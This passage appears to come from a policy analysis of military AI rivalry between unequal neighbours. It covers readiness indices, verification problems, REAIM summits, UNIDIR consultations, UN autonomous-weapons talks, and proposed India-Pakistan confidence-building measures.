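A lead in AI might also help a state get its way in negotiations without using force. In July 2026, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, tested a similar idea with data on up to 193 countries. It compared the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index with four other measures, including the IMF's preparedness index and the UN's index of e-government. A single underlying factor accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation between countries on the five measures, so a country that does well on one usually does well on the others.

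Countries with high readiness also had better digital government, more political stability and, in the limited data available, more diplomatic missions abroad. An extra 10 points of readiness, out of 100, was associated with a score 0.06 to 0.08 higher on the e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1. But rich, well-run countries tend to do well on all such measures, so these correlations do not show that readiness brings influence.

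The study therefore examined changes over time with two tests. The first used about 495 yearly observations from some 177 countries between 2019 and 2023 to check whether a country that improved its readiness had better results the following year. The second followed countries for up to three years before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy, and compared them with countries that had none. In both tests the effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

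The study hardly measured diplomacy, so its results do not show that AI has no effect on diplomacy. Its main outcome was the e-government index, which describes how well a state serves its own citizens online. That index shares several components with the readiness index, which helps explain why the two agree so well.

The UN publishes its index only every two years, and the study fills each missing year with the previous value. When it uses readiness in 2022 to predict e-government in 2023, the 2023 figure is just the 2022 figure repeated. This makes a short-run effect hard to detect, even if one exists. Three years is also very little time for a national strategy to change a country's standing abroad.

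The scores suggest that readiness and influence are different. China scored about 70 in 2023, behind Finland's 77.4, but few diplomats would call Finland more influential. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues treat readiness as a capacity that a state may or may not turn into influence. They also stress that readiness is widely spread, while a few countries and firms control advanced chips and large cloud services. A state can therefore be very good at using AI and still have little bargaining power over those who supply it.

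Influence over the rules for AI is the most plausible exception. A small state with respected experts and well-tested laws can offer other countries a model to copy, supply staff to international bodies and bring together states that want similar rules. The fifteen founding members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, all came from the upper tiers of readiness. This is only an association, and wealth could also explain it. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues propose testing whether readiness predicts which states lead such bodies and sponsor their proposals. For regional rivals, it would be more useful to test whether the state that leads in AI gets better terms from its neighbour in talks on trade, water or borders.

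## Agreements and precautions between unequal neighbours

Rivals that want to limit their competition in AI have to agree on what equal restraint means, which is difficult when they start from unequal positions. Suppose the leading state has 20 units of AI effort and the lagging state has 10. Each simple formula gives one of them a reason to refuse:

| Agreement | Leading state | Lagging state | Likely objection |
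|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at present levels | 20 | 10 | The lagging state stays in second place |
| Both cut 5 units | 15 | 5 | The ratio between them rises from 2:1 to 3:1 |
| Both cut by half | 10 | 5 | The leading state gives up twice as much |
| Common ceiling of 12 | 12 | Up to 12 | The leading state may lose its whole lead |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the classic example of a freeze on unequal terms. It held the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits still lasted for more than a decade, so a state will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rivals. But compliance was easier to verify than it would be with AI, because foreign observers could count battleships.

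Inspectors cannot verify a limit on targeting software by counting. They would have to run the software on realistic data, and would then know how to deceive it. The inspected state could also remove a feature before the visit and reinstall it afterwards. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make a related argument, that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure.

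*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that agree to pause work on the most advanced AI. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so secret work would bring results sooner with each month that passes, and after 18.9 months the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs. Halving those costs extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling them makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

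In the model, a gap can also make cheating easier to deter. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader with a wide lead has more time to discover cheating. These figures come from a hypothetical contest over far more powerful AI, so only the direction of the effects is useful for neighbours with drones and targeting software. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which may matter more to a state whose rival is just across the border.

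### Limits on conduct and limits on capability

A state can also promise not to do certain things with its AI, whatever the AI is capable of. Suppose a state gains 10 units from cheating on an agreement if nobody notices and loses 30 if its neighbour finds out. It can then expect to benefit from cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 25 per cent. Inspectors are unlikely to have that much chance of finding a hidden software feature, but border radar could easily have that much chance of detecting a large drone exercise.

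| Promise | How the neighbour could notice a breach | What checking reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on targeting accuracy | Only by testing the software | How to deceive it |
| Limit on computing power | By inspecting every large data centre | Much about civilian firms too |
| No attacks on command systems | Damage, or an intruder in its own network | Little, since the victim checks its own systems |
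| Notice of drone exercises | Many drones in the air without notice | Times and places that radar would show anyway |
| Human control of nuclear use | Hardly at all | Launch procedures |

The promise to keep nuclear use under human control is the weakest of the three promises about conduct, because a neighbour cannot watch a launch procedure. However, a government gains little by breaking it, since it has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. Each side would gain a great deal by breaking a limit on targeting accuracy.

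Most promises about conduct are *confidence-building measures*, steps that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Cold War examples included hotlines, observers at military exercises and rules for encounters between rival navies at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group held on such measures. It points out that they can start small, involve only two states and change as the technology does. But states can also drop them easily, so they are likely to be weakest in the crises they are meant for.

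### What states told UNIDIR

Before two recent summits on military AI, governments held five regional consultations in 2024 and five in 2025, with help from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Afina reports in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that in 2024 nearly every region wanted help building capacity, and that differences in resources were one of five main points of divergence. States also wanted regular, formal ways to exchange information.

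By 2025 the concerns were more specific. Afina writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it. Many said they lacked the staff, money and infrastructure to manage its risks. They worried that systems trained on data from elsewhere would not suit local conditions, and that unclear liability after a sale would leave them with no legal remedy against the supplier.

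Some participants feared that a company would sell the same system to their adversary. They discussed contract clauses to forbid this, but thought such clauses would have to be judged case by case. A small buyer has little leverage to demand one, since the supplier would want compensation for losing the neighbour's business.

Some states said that regional imbalances increase the risk of escalation. One of the 2025 consultations took place in Islamabad in June, just over five weeks after India and Pakistan stopped fighting. Participants in the consultations mentioned a lack of trust in South Asia and worried that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until it became nuclear. Afina does not say which states, or how many, held each view, so the report shows the range of concerns better than how common they are.

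Participants' fears also differed by region. African states concentrated on armed groups getting hold of AI, while Latin American participants noted that their region has no wars between states. Participants from several regions saw internal conflicts as a greater danger than war with a neighbour. A global text that satisfies all of them will probably contain little that is specific to tense borders.

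### Buying military AI in two months

Each 2025 consultation included a tabletop exercise in which participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during a worsening fictional conflict. For each system, participants voted for three of ten safeguards, so a safeguard everyone chose would receive a third of the votes. UNIDIR compared regions by share of votes because attendance differed.

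| System | Safeguards that did best across regions |
|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Full information on training and testing; control of maintenance; supplier's duty to keep it reliable |
| Swarm of surveillance drones | Supplier's duty to keep it reliable; regular performance reviews; full information |
| Decision-support system | Regular legal reviews; full information; supplier's duty to keep it reliable |

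Many participants wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance to the buyer, though most of them admitted that their countries lacked the engineers to do it. Lagging states face this problem more broadly, because they especially want independence from the supplier in the areas where they depend on it most.

Independent reviews could partly make up for missing expertise, but they received few votes overall, partly because participants worried about secrecy. Participants suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the job to a parliamentary body. In the Islamabad consultation, reviews got almost no votes and control of maintenance was popular. Participants linked this to the amount of research that government agencies in the region do themselves. European and North American participants were more open to reviews and cared much less about controlling maintenance. Few participants anywhere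 wanted to leave the supplier a back door for finding new faults, although a state that cannot maintain its own software may need one.

The second half of the exercise, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, dealt with an AI system that caused unintended harm. Participants proposed suspending the system, investigating what had gone wrong, talking to neighbouring states, and keeping such systems out of zones around sensitive sites. The votes came from attendees, including academics and people from industry, so they are not national positions. The votes covered what a buyer would ask of its supplier and did not test whether two rivals could agree on anything.

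### Military AI summits from Seoul to A Coruña

The consultations fed into a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Each summit ends with a text that states can endorse but that does not bind them. Published counts of the endorsements differ:

| Summit | RSIS | Horowitz and Kahn | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
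| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 | 35 | Did not | Did not |

The two figures for A Coruña are compatible because states can add their names after the summit. Horowitz and Kahn wrote *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* the week after the summit, while RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the count on 26 February. By then, 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed the text, just under half. Late endorsements may also explain the two figures for The Hague.

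Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mainly to the split between the United States and Europe, which made other governments reluctant to sign something that a great power might oppose. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. However, Afina notes that many states that had rejected the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations, and that some said they could not endorse it because they had no national policy on military AI yet.

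A text that 40 states endorse does nothing to ease rivalry between two neighbours if only one of them endorses it. The A Coruña text also left out three of the five main recommendations of the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to share knowledge. Lagging states would probably have gained most from the network, but RSIS thinks governments were wary of paying for new institutions.

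### ASEAN and the United Nations

In early 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on defence AI cooperation, which Afina lists among the regional efforts that participants mentioned. The statement commits members to working together but does not limit what they can build. Two members, Thailand and Cambodia, fought along their border that July and again in December. The fighting shows that belonging to the same regional body does not make neighbours safe from each other, though a statement on AI could hardly have prevented a war over territory.

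The UN has gone further on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was a Geneva conference that November for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful arms. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged the members to move towards negotiating binding rules.

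The 2026 UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the mandate. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a softened agreement. It is still more than the talks had produced in over ten years, because the experts now have to write a text.

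Support for a treaty is much wider than the outcome suggests. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Far more have voted for a general call to act in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without Russia would not restrain the neighbour Ukraine worries about.

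Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the AI that neighbours are acquiring. Decision-support systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because an officer makes the decision, even if there is little time to check the system's recommendation. The UN General Assembly adopted separate resolutions on military AI as a whole in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The second called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026.

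### Proposals for India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan disagree about limits on autonomous weapons, as one would expect from their places in the competition. Khan describes Pakistan, the lagging state, as one of the more vocal supporters of binding limits, while India prefers flexible norms that keep its technological options open. Any limit India accepted for Pakistan's sake would also restrict India's own forces facing China.

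Khan therefore proposes narrower steps that do not limit weapons. The two governments would publicly confirm that humans will control nuclear launches. They would also set up a special channel for drone incidents and informally agree to keep cyber operations away from networks connected to nuclear command. Each would require a second confirmation before its automated air defences widen their targets.

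The two countries already have several agreements of this kind, and their record is better than the politics would suggest.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Record and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on nuclear installations, 1988 | Exchange of lists of sites every 1 January | Lists exchanged every year since 1992, including January 2026; does not cover military command centres |
| Notice of exercises and rules for airspace, 1991 | Notice of large exercises; combat aircraft stay 10 km from the border | Written before either side had many drones |
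| Notice of missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' warning of ballistic missile tests | Has generally held; does not cover cruise missiles |
| Hotline between the armies' heads of operations | Regular and emergency calls | In use since the 1970s, including on the day of the 2025 ceasefire |

These arrangements have probably lasted because they require little, place the same obligations on both sides and do not restrict their forces. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 had also survived several wars, but India suspended it in April 2025, the day after the attack near Pahalgam. It secures river water for Pakistan, which lies downstream, so suspending it gave India a way to put pressure on its neighbour. Neither side could gain much by withholding a list of reactors. New AI measures seem more likely to last if they resemble the lists than if they give the weaker state a benefit that the stronger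 one can take away.

A rule on drone exercises would be the easiest to add, because officials could extend the 1991 and 2005 agreements to large drone exercises and cruise missile tests. The two armies already know how to send such notices.

The drone channel is also practical, within limits. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is long enough for a phone call. But if each call took five minutes, separate calls about 300 drones would take 25 hours, and India reported at least that many drones in one night in May 2025. The channel would therefore help with a stray drone in peacetime but be almost useless during a mass attack. Both sides must also be willing to use it. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it had a hotline but did not publicly acknowledge the launch for two days, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed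 it immediately.

The second confirmation for air defences needs no treaty, because each country would benefit from its own rule even if the other had none. The check does slow the defences, and a neighbour that knew how long it took might plan an attack around the delay. A government could therefore announce that the rule exists and keep the details secret.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent in November 2024 with a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations thought that other nuclear powers could join it. India and Pakistan do not disagree about the principle, but in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk, according to RSIS. The two countries might find it easier to make a bilateral statement in their own words. This would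 be worth having, but it would not help officers who make every decision themselves and fear losing their missiles within minutes.

The promise on cyber operations would be the most valuable of the four and the hardest to keep. The 1988 agreement works because each side lists the sites it wants protected, but neither will give the other a list of its command networks. Without one, a hacker may not know that a telephone exchange also carries nuclear orders. An intruder who is only spying looks much like one who is preparing an attack. The two governments could instead promise to avoid whole categories of systems, such as early-warning radars. This would protect less but reveal almost nothing.

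### Helping a weaker neighbour without arming it

Many of these precautions need engineers, lawyers and trained officers whom a lagging state may not have. The leading state has a selfish reason to help, as it does with civilian cyber defence. Suppose the lagging state's air defence software raises four false alarms a year about the neighbour's aircraft, and each has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a shooting. The risk of a shooting is then about 8 per cent a year. If better testing and training cut the false alarms to one a year, the risk to the leading state's pilots would fall to 2 per cent.

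But the same help might make the air defences better at shooting down real attackers. Shoker and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that safety research is separate from research on performance, so rivals can share their safety research and keep the rest to themselves, as AI companies do when they publish their safety tests. The distinction works for a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but it is less clear for weapons. Software that mistakes fewer buses for missile launchers protects civilians, but it also makes it easier to hit real launchers and their crews.

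Help is safest when it improves how an organisation chooses and supervises AI, and riskiest when it improves the AI's ability to find or hit targets.

| Type of help | What it reduces | Military value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for legal review; model contracts | Unlawful or useless purchases; dependence on one supplier | Low |
| Shared formats for reporting accidents | Repeated accidents and false accusations | Low |
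| Training officers to question software | Automation bias | Low to moderate |
| Tests for general faults, such as failure under jamming | Malfunctions in a crisis | Moderate |
| Trained targeting models, battlefield data, drone instructors | Dependence on other suppliers | High |

The first two would also address several complaints states raised with UNIDIR. A ministry with a good model contract can demand test results and settle liability before it pays. Participants wanted an international guideline on what buyers should ask of suppliers, and anyone could publish one without giving either neighbour an advantage.

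Who provides the help also matters. If a patron trains only one side's officers, the other side may see this as preparation for war, even if the course is about law. A neutral institute could offer the same course to both, which would help the lagging state more because the leading one already has most of the knowledge. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations repeatedly asked for neutral settings, but also wondered who would pay while governments are cutting international aid. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to take on this work through the REAIM summits, whether or not the United States and China take part. This seems sensible for general training, although South Korea and Spain also sell weapons, so their customers' rivals would not see them as neutral.

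Reducing a customer's dependence and preventing misuse can require opposite choices. A supplier that hands over its software completely, as many participants in the tabletop exercise wanted, can no longer cut the customer off in a crisis, but it also can't stop the customer from using the software to attack a neighbour or passing it to an armed group. For targeting systems, a supplier worried about misuse could keep control of updates and promise long notice before ending the service. Software for logistics or maintenance is much less dangerous if misused, so the supplier could transfer it in full and train local engineers to look after it.
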